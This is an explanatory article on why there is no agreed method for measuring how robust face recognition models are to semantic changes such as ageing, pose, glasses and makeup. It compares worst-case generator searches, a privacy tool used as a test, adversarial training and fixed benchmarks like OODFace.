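# Measuring the semantic robustness of face recognition: why there is no agreed method

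## Face recognition and what semantic robustness means

Face recognition is the automatic comparison of face images to decide whether they show the same person. People use it to unlock phones, border agencies to check travellers against their passports, and police forces to search stored portraits. The task is close to solved on ordinary photographs. The best-known public test set, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), holds 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) reports that most recent systems approach 100% accuracy on it. But people age, smile, turn their heads, and put on glasses or makeup between photographs. A face recognition model is semantically robust if it still recognises a person after such changes. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure this.

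### From a photograph to a decision

Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), breaks the process into steps. Software finds the face in the photograph and aligns it. A neural network then turns the aligned face into an embedding (also called a template or feature vector), which is a list of usually a few hundred numbers that represents the face. The individual numbers have no everyday meaning. For example, none of them stands for the length of the nose. Training brings embeddings of the same person close together and pushes those of different people apart.

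A comparison step then computes a match score from two embeddings. Research models mostly use cosine similarity, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of both lists:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The score is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. Commercial products use their own scales. For the same pair of photographs, Grother lists a score of 6803.72 from one company's algorithm and 0.4118 from another's, and both are strong matches. A score therefore can't be interpreted until the system's owner sets, as a matter of policy, a threshold T above which the system declares the two faces the same person.

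A small invented example shows how glasses can change the outcome. Suppose that embeddings have only three numbers, that T is 0.50, and that Anna has enrolled one photograph:

- Anna's enrolled photograph: (0.60, 0.80, 0.00)
- Anna today, without glasses: (0.60, 0.48, 0.64)
- Anna today, with glasses: (0.60, 0.00, 0.80)

Each list has length 1, so the score is the sum of the products. Without glasses it is 0.36 + 0.384 + 0 = 0.744, and the system accepts Anna. With glasses it is 0.36 + 0 + 0 = 0.36, and the system rejects her. At a threshold of 0.30 the system would accept Anna both times, but it would also accept more strangers.

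Real scores shift in the same way. *ByeGlassesGAN* (2020) introduced a tool that erases eyeglasses from photographs. Erasing them brought the embedding closer to that of a real glasses-free photograph of the same person in 1,335 of 1,710 pairs. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) compared the scores of good-quality photographs before and after adding sunglasses. With one widely used model, same-person scores shifted by about 2.7 standard deviations for women and 2.8 for men, while scores between different people shifted by less than half a standard deviation.

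### Two tasks and two kinds of error

Verification compares one face with one claimed identity (1:1), as when a phone unlocks. Identification searches for a face in a gallery of many (1:N). It returns a list of likely identities with their scores, according to NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors*.

The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Some papers call the FMR the false positive rate and report one minus the FNMR as the true positive rate. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR, so an FNMR means little without the FMR at the same threshold.

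How strict the threshold should be depends on the use. NIST suggests that one false match in 10,000 might be a reasonable rate for a phone. At the same rate, a search of 12 million portraits would produce about 1,200 false matches, if we simplify by treating the search as 12 million separate comparisons.

Changes in appearance mainly affect the FNMR, because they lower the scores of genuine pairs. But they can also raise the FMR. Grother shows both rates rising as a head turns away from the camera. A test with only same-person pairs cannot detect those extra false matches.

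Results also depend on which model one tests, even when the change in the face is the same. Grother runs two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through old and new algorithms. Two algorithms from 2014 fail to match them. One gives the pair a score that 48% of comparisons between strangers would reach, and the other gives a score that one in 500 would reach. With algorithms from 2024 and 2025, fewer than one in two million comparisons between strangers would score as high as the Lennon pair.

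### Semantic edits and pixel noise

Much of the research on the robustness of neural networks concerns a different sort of change, in which an attacker changes the network's answer by adding noise to an image that is too faint for a person to notice. Researchers set a limit on the noise, called ε, which might allow each pixel to change by at most 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

A semantic edit is a change that a person would describe in words, such as ageing the face, adding a smile, turning the head or putting on glasses. It can alter thousands of pixels by large amounts, and anyone can see it. *STYLEAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) notes that faint noise is hard to preserve through a real camera, whereas changing pose or applying makeup is easy.

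Robustness to pixel noise is easier to measure, though. People can't see the noise, so there is no question whether the picture still shows the same person, and two laboratories that choose the same ε at least allow changes of the same size. Semantic edits have neither advantage, and most of the disagreement about method starts there.

### The general definition, and what it leaves open for faces

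A general definition comes from software testing. Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SEFAR*, present a framework for testing vision models, SeFaR, and define semantic-feature robustness as follows:

∀x ∈ X, ∀f ∈ F: N(x) = N(Δ(x, f))

N is the model, X the set of possible inputs, F a list of semantic features, and Δ(x, f) the input x after an edit to feature f. In words, the model's output stays the same whenever a listed feature of an input is edited. The framework's designers credit the idea to Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025), who contrast feature-based robustness with pixel-based robustness in *RBT4DNN*. *RBT4DNN* includes faces, but the task there is to detect eyeglasses regardless of the wearer's hair, not to identify the wearer.

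The SeFaR experiments use images from roads and rovers. One requirement is that a car must not accelerate when another vehicle is close ahead in the same lane. The editing tool changes the colour of the vehicle ahead, and the model should still not accelerate. This works because colour clearly doesn't affect whether a vehicle is there. SeFaR relies on domain experts to list such irrelevant features, and its designers warn that the test becomes ill-defined if an edited feature is relevant to the requirement.

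To apply the definition to faces, one first has to adjust it. The output of a face recognition model is an embedding, and almost any visible edit will alter some number in it, so strict equality would fail every model. It is the decision that has to stay the same. If E(x) is the embedding of photograph x, and r is a reference photograph of the same person, the requirement for verification becomes:

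if s(E(x), E(r)) ≥ T, then s(E(Δ(x, f)), E(r)) ≥ T

The definition now includes the threshold and the choice of reference photograph, but a tester still has to decide which features to list, how large an edit to allow, and who certifies that the person is unchanged.

The lists of variations differ between research groups. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, 2022) varies pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses. *OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses ten variations, which include closed eyes and makeup but not gender. Shapira and colleagues ran a search that could alter the face in any direction available in an image generator (a model that produces face images from numerical codes), without starting from a list. They worked out afterwards that the main directions corresponded to changes such as ageing,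 lighting and pose.

The SeFaR formula has no term for the size of a change. Taken literally, it would require a model to match a portrait of a 20-year-old with any image of the same person at 90. An older definition, in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (2019), does set a limit. It describes each scene by semantic parameters θ, from which a renderer draws the image, and requires a stable output only for parameters within a distance ε of θ. But there is no agreed unit of distance that covers both ten years of ageing and a 30-degree turn of the head.

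It is even harder to certify that an altered face still belongs to the same person. Repainting a truck does not stop it being a truck, but adding a few years to a face and slightly changing the jaw may turn it into someone else's, in which case a model is right to reject it. Some researchers judge this themselves and others ask volunteers, and there is no agreement on whose judgement should count.

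### Three scores for ArcFace

The complaint that the field lacks a common method goes back to February 2022, when Pérez and colleagues wrote that there was "still no consensus regarding a methodology" for studying semantic robustness, and no standard assessment. By then several groups had fooled face recognition models with physical accessories, image generators or simulated faces. Pérez and colleagues proposed their own method. Nearly three years later, Kang and colleagues still called the fair evaluation of models within a unified framework an open problem, and built a different test.

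Published results for ArcFace, a well-known method from 2019 for training face recognition models, show what this means in practice. Three groups have each reported how well a model of that name copes with semantic edits:

| Source | What the percentage counts | Edits | Network trained with ArcFace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | Generated faces still identified among 100,000 | The most harmful that a search found | Public InsightFace release | 84.9% |
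| Kang and colleagues | Correct decisions on LFW pairs | Average over ten fixed variations at five strengths (LFW-V) | IR-SE50 | 96.8% |
| Shapira and colleagues | Same-person LFW pairs still accepted, threshold set at 1% FMR | The most harmful that a search (BoundStyle) found at its largest budget | MobileFaceNet | 45.0% |

ArcFace would seem nearly immune to changes of appearance to a reader who knew only the middle figure, and unfit for use to one who knew only the last.

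The percentages also have different chance levels. Random guessing would score one in 100,000 on the task of Pérez and colleagues, 1% at the threshold that Shapira and colleagues set, and about 50% on LFW-V, where half the pairs show the same person.

Some of the gap between 96.8% and 45.0% may come from the models as well as the protocol. ArcFace is a method for training a network, and the underlying networks, called backbones, differ between these results. MobileFaceNet in particular is a small model designed for phones.

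There is some evidence on how much the choice of network affects the score. Kang and colleagues tested a second ArcFace model, with an IResNet50 backbone, and it scored 97.2%, less than half a point above the first. Shapira and colleagues tested seven models on LFW at the largest budget, and the scores ranged from 39.5% to 52.6%, a spread of 13 points. When they kept the ArcFace model fixed and raised only the budget, from 1 to 3, its score fell from 94.4% to 45.0%, a drop of 49 points. None of these comparisons isolates the backbone across all three protocols, and nobody seems to have run one ArcFace network through all of them. Still, the rules of the test appear to affect the score a good deal more than the choice of network does.

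The 45.0% figure also has a sampling error of roughly seven points either way, because it rests on 216 pairs. A more serious problem is that human volunteers accepted only 33.2% of the same-person pairs at that budget, compared with about 85% when the photographs were unedited. Some of the model's "errors" may therefore be pairs that no longer show the same person.

The three figures come from only two of the four main approaches to measuring semantic robustness. Worst-case search, used by Pérez and colleagues and by Shapira and colleagues, looks for the edit within a set limit that does the most harm to the particular model under test. Fixed sets of edited faces, such as LFW-V, test every model on the same images. Tests on real photographs use unedited collections such as AgeDB-30, which pairs photographs taken about 30 years apart, or CFP-FP, which pairs frontal views with profiles. Certificates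 are mathematical proofs that a model's answer stays the same for every edit within a stated region, including edits that nobody has tried.

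## Worst-case search with image generators

A test set usually holds only a few photographs of each person, so a model can score above 99% on it and still fail under some combination of changes that nobody photographed. Suppose a model recognises Anna in 499 out of 500 plausible pictures of her, and the exception shows her with new glasses and her head slightly turned. A test that draws one of these pictures at random will almost certainly record a success. A worst-case search tries to find the exception, and if it does, the model counts as failing on Anna.

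In symbols, let c(x, δ) be 1 if the model still recognises face x after the edit δ, and 0 if it does not. Let S be the set of edits that the test allows. Over n faces, the quantity of interest is

robust accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ min c(xᵢ, δ), with the minimum over all δ in S

An ordinary test would average over δ instead of taking the minimum. Here, a single harmful edit anywhere in S makes a face's contribution 0.

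Nobody can try every edit in S, so researchers report the share of faces for which their search found no edit that causes an error. That share is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, since a better search can lower it but not raise it.

One can also drop the limit on the edits and measure the smallest edit that breaks recognition of each face.

### The case for searching, and its forerunners

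Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues (2021) make the clearest case for testing in a simulator in *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models*. They argue that labelled photographs are expensive and that most collections leave lighting and similar conditions to chance, so even a large collection may miss the combination that causes errors. In a simulator, the tester sets every condition. Their simulator used FLAME, a 3D head model built from 3,800 scans, which computes a face from numbers for shape, expression and pose. Each test pair showed the same invented person once from the front and once in profile. The search drew some settings, measured the match scores, and shifted its next draws towards the settings that had scored worst.

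On 100 randomly drawn people, an ArcFace network was right 99% of the time, close to its 99.1% on LFW. In 100 runs of the search, its accuracy was 36%. This gap overstates the search's advantage, because each run could take up to 200 iterations, while the random test drew each person only once. A second experiment, with 62 adjustable numbers, allows a fairer comparison. The search broke recognition in 51 of 100 runs, while random sampling produced one failure in 1,000 draws. One failure is weak evidence for a rate, but if that rate holds, 200 random draws would include at least one failure about 18% of the time. The search does help, but part of any worst-case score reflects how many attempts the tester allows.

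Ruiz and colleagues also checked whether simulated failures correspond to real weaknesses. They took a set of training photographs, removed all faces turned far to one side, trained a network on the rest, and tested it on simulated heads. Its match scores fell furthest below those of a normally trained network when the heads were turned to that side.

Both images in this design come from the same shape and texture settings, so there is little doubt that they show the same person. But the search selects which people to test, not how to edit a given person. It often ended at unusual heads, with long noses, tucked jaws or lopsided features.

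Earlier groups had edited pictures of specific people. *SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) changed one attribute at a time in photographs of celebrities, from a list of 17 that mostly concerned expression and hair colour. An image editor produced, say, a blonde version of a dark-haired person. The search then blended the original and the blonde version inside the editor's network, with separate proportions for each part of the image, until the blended image's embedding was close enough to that of another chosen person. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) searched over several attributes at once and found more failures when more attributes could be adjusted. However, it tested a network that sorts faces into male and female, which is a much simpler task than telling people apart.

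Tong, Chen and colleagues, in *FACESEC*, came closest to a general protocol. They describe a test by four choices:

- the type of change;
- how much the tester knows about the system;
- whether the aim is to make the system miss a person or confuse them with someone else;
- whether each image gets its own change or a whole batch shares one.

They tested five recognition systems in this way. The changes were faint pixel noise and patterned glasses frames, stickers and face masks, so the framework does not test the effects of ageing or smiling.

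### Five directions and a shared budget

Pérez and colleagues combine a search of this kind with explicit limits on each attribute. They use StyleGAN, a face generator that Karras, Laine and Aila introduced in 2019. StyleGAN turns a code w, a list of 512 numbers, into a realistic image of a face. A small change to the code makes a small change to the face, but most such changes have no simple description. InterFaceGAN, a method from 2020, finds directions in the space of codes that correspond to changes with a simple description. For instance, moving a code along the smile direction makes the face smile more.

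Pérez and colleagues use five of these directions: pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses. An edit δ is then a list of five numbers, each of which gives the distance to move along one direction v:

w* = w + δ₁v₁ + δ₂v₂ + δ₃v₃ + δ₄v₄ + δ₅v₅

StyleGAN generates the edited face from the new code w*. The search now covers five dimensions instead of 512, and every edit it finds can be described in words.

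Each attribute has a budget, the furthest the code may move in that attribute's direction. The budgets are 0.5 for pose, age and eyeglasses, 0.2 for gender and 0.8 for smile. These are distances in StyleGAN's code space and don't translate into degrees or years. Pérez and colleagues chose them by looking at many generated faces and judging how far the code could move before the face arguably belonged to someone else.

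An edit that used all five budgets in full would probably change the person, even if no single one of its parts did. The edit as a whole must therefore satisfy a joint limit:

√[(pose/0.5)² + (age/0.5)² + (gender/0.2)² + (smile/0.8)² + (glasses/0.5)²] ≤ 1

The edits that satisfy this constraint form an ellipsoid, a stretched ball whose half-axes are the five budgets. Using up the budget for one attribute leaves nothing for the other four. The restriction is severe because the ellipsoid fills only about 16% of the box that five independent limits would allow.

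For example, an edit might have pose 0.3, age 0.3 and smile 0.4. Divided by their budgets, these become 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. Their squares sum to 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.97, and the square root is 0.985, so the test allows the edit. Adding eyeglasses at 0.25, half their budget, raises the sum to 1.22 and the root to about 1.10. The edit is now too large, although each of its four parts is well within its own budget.

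When this happens, the search replaces the edit with the nearest point on the surface of the ellipsoid. In the example, pose and age drop to 0.268, smile to 0.382 and eyeglasses to 0.223. The smile value falls by less than 5% and the others by about 11%, because the ellipsoid is longest in the smile direction.

The search uses projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method from research on pixel noise. It starts from a random edit inside the ellipsoid. The generator and the recognition model are both neural networks, so software can calculate how a tiny change to each of the five numbers would affect the model's answer. The search takes a step in the direction that harms the answer most, moves back to the ellipsoid if the step has left it, and repeats. For each face, the search runs from ten starting points and takes ten steps from each.

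### What the search found on generated faces

The gallery contained one image of each of 100,000 generated people, and Pérez and colleagues ran the search on 5,000 of them. An edit counts as harmful if the edited face matches somebody else in the gallery better than it matches its own original, so no threshold is needed. Accuracy starts at 100% because each unedited face is identical to its gallery image.

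| Model | Faces for which the search broke recognition | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 753 of 5,000 | 84.9% |
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | 1,154 of 5,000 | 76.9% |
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 1,449 of 5,000 | 71.0% |

FaceNet is an older recognition model, and CASIA-WebFace and VGGFace2 are collections of training photographs. For all three models, the harmful edits relied most on adding or removing eyeglasses.

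These results depend heavily on the budgets. ArcFace's robust accuracy was 98.3% with every budget at a quarter of its normal size, and 4.1% with every budget at eight times its normal size. Pérez and colleagues warn that budgets above the normal size may change the person in the image.

They also ran a minimum-perturbation search adapted from Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), which sets no fixed limit on the size of an edit. FAB picks ten other people from the gallery, looks for the smallest edit that would make the model confuse the face with one of them, and keeps the smallest it finds. The size of an edit is the square root in the formula above, so an edit of size 1 is on the edge of the ellipsoid. FAB broke recognition for all 5,000 faces. Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues report average edit sizes of 3.17 for ArcFace and 2.68 and 2.44 for the two FaceNets in the later published version of the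 work, *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*.

The true averages must be lower than these, because FAB missed many smaller harmful edits. With ArcFace, it found only three harmful edits of size 1 or less, but PGD had already found such edits for 753 of the same faces, so FAB missed a smaller edit for at least 750 of them. Pérez and colleagues suspect that FAB's steps are not well suited to the task. PGD may miss harmful edits too, and only a certificate can prove that none exist.

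ArcFace's robust accuracy of 84.9% comes from edits that the search picked, so it does not predict that the model will fail for 15% of the people who use it. Nobody knows how often a given mixture of new glasses, older skin and turned head occurs in front of a real camera. Defenders of worst-case testing accept this. Ruiz and colleagues describe their targets as plausible scenes that might be rare, and they want to find them before someone deploys the model where a mistake could be serious. The score is useful for that purpose and for comparing models.

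### BoundStyle and real photographs

In practice, a recognition system compares two photographs taken on different days, which already differ before anyone edits them. A generated person has no second photograph, so BoundStyle, the search that Shapira and colleagues published in September 2026, starts from pairs of real photographs of the same person.

A real photograph has no code, so researchers have to find one that reproduces it, a process called inversion. BoundStyle uses StyleGAN3, a 2021 successor to StyleGAN. An encoder network initially estimates the code, and an optimiser adjusts it until the generated image closely resembles the photograph. Pivotal tuning then slightly retrains the generator so that later edits preserve the person's appearance.

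The search then changes the code l of one photograph in order to lower its match score with the other photograph, r:

minimise s(E(G(l + δ)), E(r)), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ β

G is the generator, E produces the embedding, and s is cosine similarity. ‖δ‖ is the length of the edit, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A single limit β on this length replaces the five directions and their five budgets. Projection is also simpler. With a limit of 3, it shrinks an edit of length 4 to three quarters of its size. BoundStyle starts from a random edit within the limit and takes 30 steps.

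To the 216 LFW pairs Shapira and colleagues added 156 from VGG-Face, another set of photographs, which makes 372 in all. They set each model's threshold, at 1% FMR, on unedited LFW pairs. Averaging their results over the seven models gives the following picture, with the lowest and highest model in brackets:

| Distance limit β | Pairs still accepted, LFW | Pairs still accepted, VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|
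| No edit | 99.2% (99.1–99.5) | 99.0% (97.4–100) |
| 1 | 93.1% (90.3–94.9) | 81.3% (75.6–85.3) |
| 1.5 | 86.0% (83.3–88.9) | 72.6% (67.3–80.8) |
| 2 | 74.1% (69.4–78.7) | 59.7% (52.6–65.4) |
| 3 | 45.8% (39.5–52.6) | 37.1% (32.0–45.5) |

With the same limit of β = 1, the average drops by 18 points on VGG-Face but only 6 on LFW, even though the models do almost equally well on both before any edit. A distance limit alone therefore doesn't determine how hard the test is. At β = 3, human volunteers rejected most of the same-person pairs, and Shapira and colleagues describe this setting as a stress test rather than a realistic one.

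### DiffPrivate, a privacy tool used as a test

For comparison, Shapira and colleagues ran a second search, DiffPrivate, on the same pairs. Le and Carlsson (2025) designed it to protect privacy. Companies and police forces collect pictures from social media and use face recognition to link other photographs to them. DiffPrivate is meant to let people alter their pictures slightly before posting them, so that friends still recognise the face but software does not.

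DiffPrivate alters face photographs using diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. It first converts a photograph into a code that the model can turn back into the photograph. The perturb-based mode uses the image generator Stable Diffusion and makes subtle changes to the code over several steps, targeting the features that carry identity. The edit-based mode uses a diffusion autoencoder, which has a separate code for high-level features such as expression and age, and changes those features directly.

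Shapira and colleagues also tested DiffPrivate with distance limits from 1 to 6. At 6, the seven models still accepted 35% of the LFW pairs and 16% of the VGG-Face pairs on average, so DiffPrivate reduced acceptance more at its largest limit than BoundStyle did at its own. But the two limits are distances in different code spaces, and neither can be converted into the other. Some of DiffPrivate's effect also seems to come from faint pixel noise rather than visible edits.

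DiffPrivate is far slower than BoundStyle, averaging 79.1 seconds per image compared with 8.3. At those speeds, testing one model at one distance limit on the 372 pairs takes over eight hours with DiffPrivate and about 51 minutes with BoundStyle. When Shapira and colleagues limited each search to six seconds per image, DiffPrivate left a ResNet model's accuracy on LFW at 98.6%, even with no distance limit, while BoundStyle reduced it to 50.9% at β = 3.

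The edits that BoundStyle finds for one model also tend to work on others. Shapira and colleagues measure this by dividing the success rate on the other models by the success rate on the targeted model. The ratio is 0.76 on LFW and 0.86 on VGG-Face, compared with 0.43 and 0.68 for DiffPrivate. This could mean that the seven models share the same weaknesses. But the ratio would also be high if the edits had turned the faces into other people's, because every good model should reject those.

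### Training on the failures

Speed matters because Shapira and colleagues wanted to use the search for training as well as for testing. Adversarial training means generating harmful edits while a model trains and teaching the model to handle them. Their version, StyleAT, fine-tunes an existing recognition model on three kinds of image: original photographs, photographs edited by BoundStyle, and edited photographs with faint pixel noise on top. All three use the same measure of error, the triplet loss:

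loss = max(0, s(n, a) − s(p, a) + μ)

Here a and p are embeddings of the same person, and n is the stranger's embedding in the current batch that is most similar to a. The loss is zero once the same-person score exceeds the stranger's by at least the margin μ. To save time, BoundStyle takes only three steps per image during training. Training each model on 52,269 pairs of photographs still took about four days on eight graphics processors.

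Shapira and colleagues trained two of the seven models in this way, ResNet and RepVGG. The table gives the percentage of same-person pairs accepted before and after training, when BoundStyle searches against the model under test:

| Model and photographs | β = 1 | β = 1.5 | β = 2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, LFW | 93.5 → 97.7 | 83.8 → 91.7 | 70.8 → 84.3 | 39.5 → 50.7 |
| RepVGG, LFW | 92.6 → 97.2 | 83.3 → 92.1 | 69.4 → 84.7 | 40.5 → 54.3 |
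| ResNet, VGG-Face | 84.0 → 88.5 | 72.4 → 81.4 | 59.6 → 65.4 | 34.6 → 35.3 |
| RepVGG, VGG-Face | 80.8 → 89.1 | 71.2 → 80.8 | 60.3 → 69.9 | 32.0 → 35.7 |

Training helped in every case, by up to 15 points, and accuracy on unedited photographs stayed above 99%. The gains on LFW from β = 1.5 upwards are too large to be sampling error. The gains on VGG-Face are less certain and nearly vanish at β = 3. StyleAT also helped by up to 21 points against DiffPrivate, which was not used in the training. Against BoundStyle at β = 3, an older defence that trains on adversarial patches did worse than no defence.

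The trained models score much higher on a less demanding test, in which Shapira and colleagues applied edits that a search had found for the original models. With DiffPrivate at its largest limit, the trained RepVGG accepted 88.9% of the LFW pairs in this test, but 50.0% when the search ran directly against it with the same photographs and limit. A robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester ran the search against the model being scored.

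Some of the gain may also not be an improvement. StyleAT trains with edits at β = 3, where people mostly no longer saw the same person, so a model may learn to accept some pairs that a person would reject. The score counts only same-person pairs, so it would not show whether the trained models also accept more edited photographs of strangers.

### How the two tests differ

Both tests search the code space of a StyleGAN generator by following gradients, and both report a robust accuracy. They have little else in common:

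| | Pérez and colleagues | Shapira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test faces | 5,000 generated faces | 372 pairs of real photographs |
| Directions of editing | Pose, age, gender, smile, eyeglasses | Any |
| Limit on the edit | Ellipsoid with five budgets | One distance, from 1 to 3 |
| Reference image | The same image before the edit | A different photograph of the person |
| What counts as failure | Someone else in a gallery of 100,000 scores higher | The score falls below a threshold set at 1% FMR |
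| Search per face | Ten steps from each of ten starts | 30 steps from one start |
| Models | Three | Seven |

The two definitions of failure can give opposite results for the same image. Suppose the threshold is 0.40, and an edited face scores 0.35 with its reference image and 0.30 with the most similar stranger. Pérez and colleagues would count this as a success because the right person still ranks first, while Shapira and colleagues would count it as a failure because 0.35 is below the threshold. If the scores were 0.55 and 0.60 instead, the results would be reversed, so neither definition is always stricter. The ranking test suits identification, and the threshold test suits verification.

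The choice of reference image affects what we can conclude from a failure. If the reference is the unedited image, only the edit can have caused the failure. With a second photograph, the pair may already have been close to the threshold because of different lighting or a gap of several years, so that a very small edit was enough. Using a second photograph is closer to real use, but makes it harder to determine how much of the failure is due to the edit.

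With named directions, a tester can report which attribute caused the failure and leave out changes that should alter the model's answer. A free search can also find changes the tester didn't think of in advance. But some of the main directions that BoundStyle found also altered the shape of the nose or the width of the face, which people use to tell one another apart, so these directions would not belong on a list of harmless variations.

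Faces are easy to generate in large numbers, and a sample of 5,000 reduces the sampling error of ArcFace's 84.9% to about one percentage point either way, compared with roughly seven for the LFW pairs. But the generated faces may not represent real people. Pérez and colleagues note that StyleGAN's training photographs are presumably biased, which limits the variety of the faces it generates. A larger sample from the same generator would not correct that.

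## Fixed test sets of edited faces

A fixed test set is a collection of photographs that someone edits once and publishes. Testing a model then only requires running it on the images and counting its errors. A worst-case search, by contrast, has to be run again for every model, and the searches by Pérez and colleagues and by Shapira and colleagues also need the model's gradients, which a company that sells face recognition over the internet does not release. With a fixed test set, two laboratories that test the same model should get the same score, and a gap between two models can't arise because a search happened to work better on one of them.

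### A pattern from image classification

Most fixed test sets of edited faces copy the design of ImageNet-C. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C for networks that sort photographs into categories. It contains the test images of ImageNet, a standard collection, damaged in 15 ways, such as noise, blur and fog. Each type of damage has five levels of severity, which makes 75 damaged versions of the test set. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure how well networks handle common damage rather than the worst case.

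An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), sets out the scoring. For each type of damage c, one adds up the network's error rates at the five levels and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

CE(c) = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

Suppose a network errs on 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40% of the foggy images, and AlexNet on 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70%. Dividing the network's sum, 150, by AlexNet's, 300, gives a corruption error of 0.5 for fog. The overall score is the average over the 15 corruption types. Without this division, the types that are hard for every network would dominate the average.

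Researchers apply even this format differently. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports a plain average beside the AlexNet-weighted one, and notes that researchers have prepared the ImageNet-C data in slightly different ways. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level 5 because the damage often hides the object to be recognised. Similarly, edits at the upper levels of a face test set may remove the person's identity.

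### Thirty ways to alter a face

OODFace, the benchmark by Kang and colleagues on which ArcFace scored 96.8%, applies the pattern to face recognition. It has 20 corruptions and 10 appearance variations, each at five levels. The corruptions imitate bad weather and lighting, faulty sensors, movement, noisy processing, and objects in front of the face. Most have explicit settings. For example, random occlusion covers 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25% of the image.

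The appearance variations are semantic edits, and they come from four different tools:

| Edit | Tool | Levels 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Younger; older | PTI | Mild to marked |
| Mouth closed; mouth open | PTI | Slight to full |
| Head turned left; turned right | PTI | Slight turn to full side view |
| Eyes closed; eyes open | GANSpace | Slight to full |
| Bangs and glasses | HiSD | Clear glasses; bangs; reflective glasses; clear glasses with bangs; reflective glasses with bangs |
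| Makeup | BeautyGAN | Japanese, Korean, retro, flashy and smoky-eyes styles |

PTI, the pivotal tuning method that BoundStyle also uses, reproduces a real photograph in a StyleGAN generator. GANSpace uses principal component analysis to find the main directions in which a generator's faces vary, and moves a face along one of them. HiSD, which adds accessories, and BeautyGAN, which transfers makeup, are separate networks.

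"Level 5" has no common meaning across the ten edits. Kang and colleagues describe the levels of ageing and rotation in words, without giving years or degrees. The five makeup levels are five styles, which they rank by how much each seems to interfere with the face. AdaFace, a recognition model from 2022, scores 99.67% at makeup level 1 and 99.78% at level 5, so the style ranked most severe is the easiest for this model.

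Kang and colleagues apply all 30 changes to three public collections. The appearance versions are called LFW-V, CFP-V and YTF-V:

- LFW-V uses the 6,000 standard pairs from LFW.
- CFP-V uses 7,000 frontal-to-profile pairs of 500 celebrities from CFP-FP.
- YTF-V uses 5,000 pairs of still frames, each taken from the middle of a YouTube video.

With ten edits at five levels, LFW-V requires 300,000 comparisons per model. Some of these compare faces of different people, so LFW-V, unlike BoundStyle's test, also counts false matches caused by an edit as errors.

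### Computing the score

If Acc(v, s) is the share of correct decisions for variation v at severity s, the average accuracy is

Acc_var = (1/10) Σᵥ (1/5) Σₛ Acc(v, s)

and the relative error compares this with the accuracy on unedited photographs:

relative error = (Acc_clean − Acc_var) / Acc_clean

The same formula applies to a single edit. When PTI makes the faces younger, AdaFace scores 96.82, 96.77, 96.69, 96.40 and 95.74% at the five levels, an average of 96.48%. On unedited LFW it scores 99.83%, so the relative error is (99.83 − 96.48) / 99.83 = 3.36%.

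AdaFace makes about ten errors on the 6,000 unedited pairs and about 211 on the edited ones. Most of the loss in accuracy occurs at level 1, and the four further levels together lower accuracy by only about one more percentage point.

OODFace, unlike ImageNet-C, does not weight its types of change by difficulty. A ResNet50 model scores 69.0% under salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, and 99.5% when the colours shift. The noise therefore lowers the corruption average far more than the colour shift does. The ten appearance scores are closer together, so they influence their average more evenly.

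### Results for 19 models and three services

The 19 models form three groups, which allow some controlled comparisons. Eight are well-known published models, from FaceNet (2015) to TopoFR (2024). Six more use different network architectures but the same training loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. The other five share one architecture but use different losses.

The published averages on LFW-V range from 94.8% for SphereFace, a 2017 model, to 97.5% for AdaFace, with ArcFace at 96.8%. Each average covers eleven scores, ten for the edits and one for the unedited photographs. On the ten edits alone, the range is 94.5% to 97.2%, and ArcFace averages 96.6%. AdaFace is first or joint first on every edit, but its lead is small. The third-placed model is less than a quarter of a point behind, or about 14 pairs in 6,000.

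Architecture and loss function both have small effects, changing the average by up to 1.1 and 1.0 points respectively. Ageing and rejuvenation lower scores the most overall and makeup the least, but eight of the ten edits lower AdaFace's score by almost the same amount, so the editing tools may be causing part of the drop.

The main finding of Kang and colleagues is that robustness to appearance variations depends strongly on accuracy on unedited photographs, while robustness to corruptions does not. Six of the models illustrate it, here with the appearance average taken over the ten edits alone:

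| Model | Unedited LFW | Appearance variations | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace | 99.8% | 97.2% | 95.2% |
| TopoFR | 99.8% | 96.9% | 92.5% |
| ArcFace | 99.5% | 96.6% | 95.2% |
| MobileNet | 99.4% | 96.0% | 87.5% |
| FaceNet | 99.2% | 95.7% | 92.5% |
| SphereFace | 98.2% | 94.5% | 84.6% |

The models' appearance scores fall in the same order as their unedited scores, but their corruption scores follow that order less consistently. Across all 19 models, the correlation with unedited accuracy is 0.98 for the appearance variations and 0.77 for the corruptions. The contrast is real, but 0.77 is too high to call a "weak correlation", as Kang and colleagues do.

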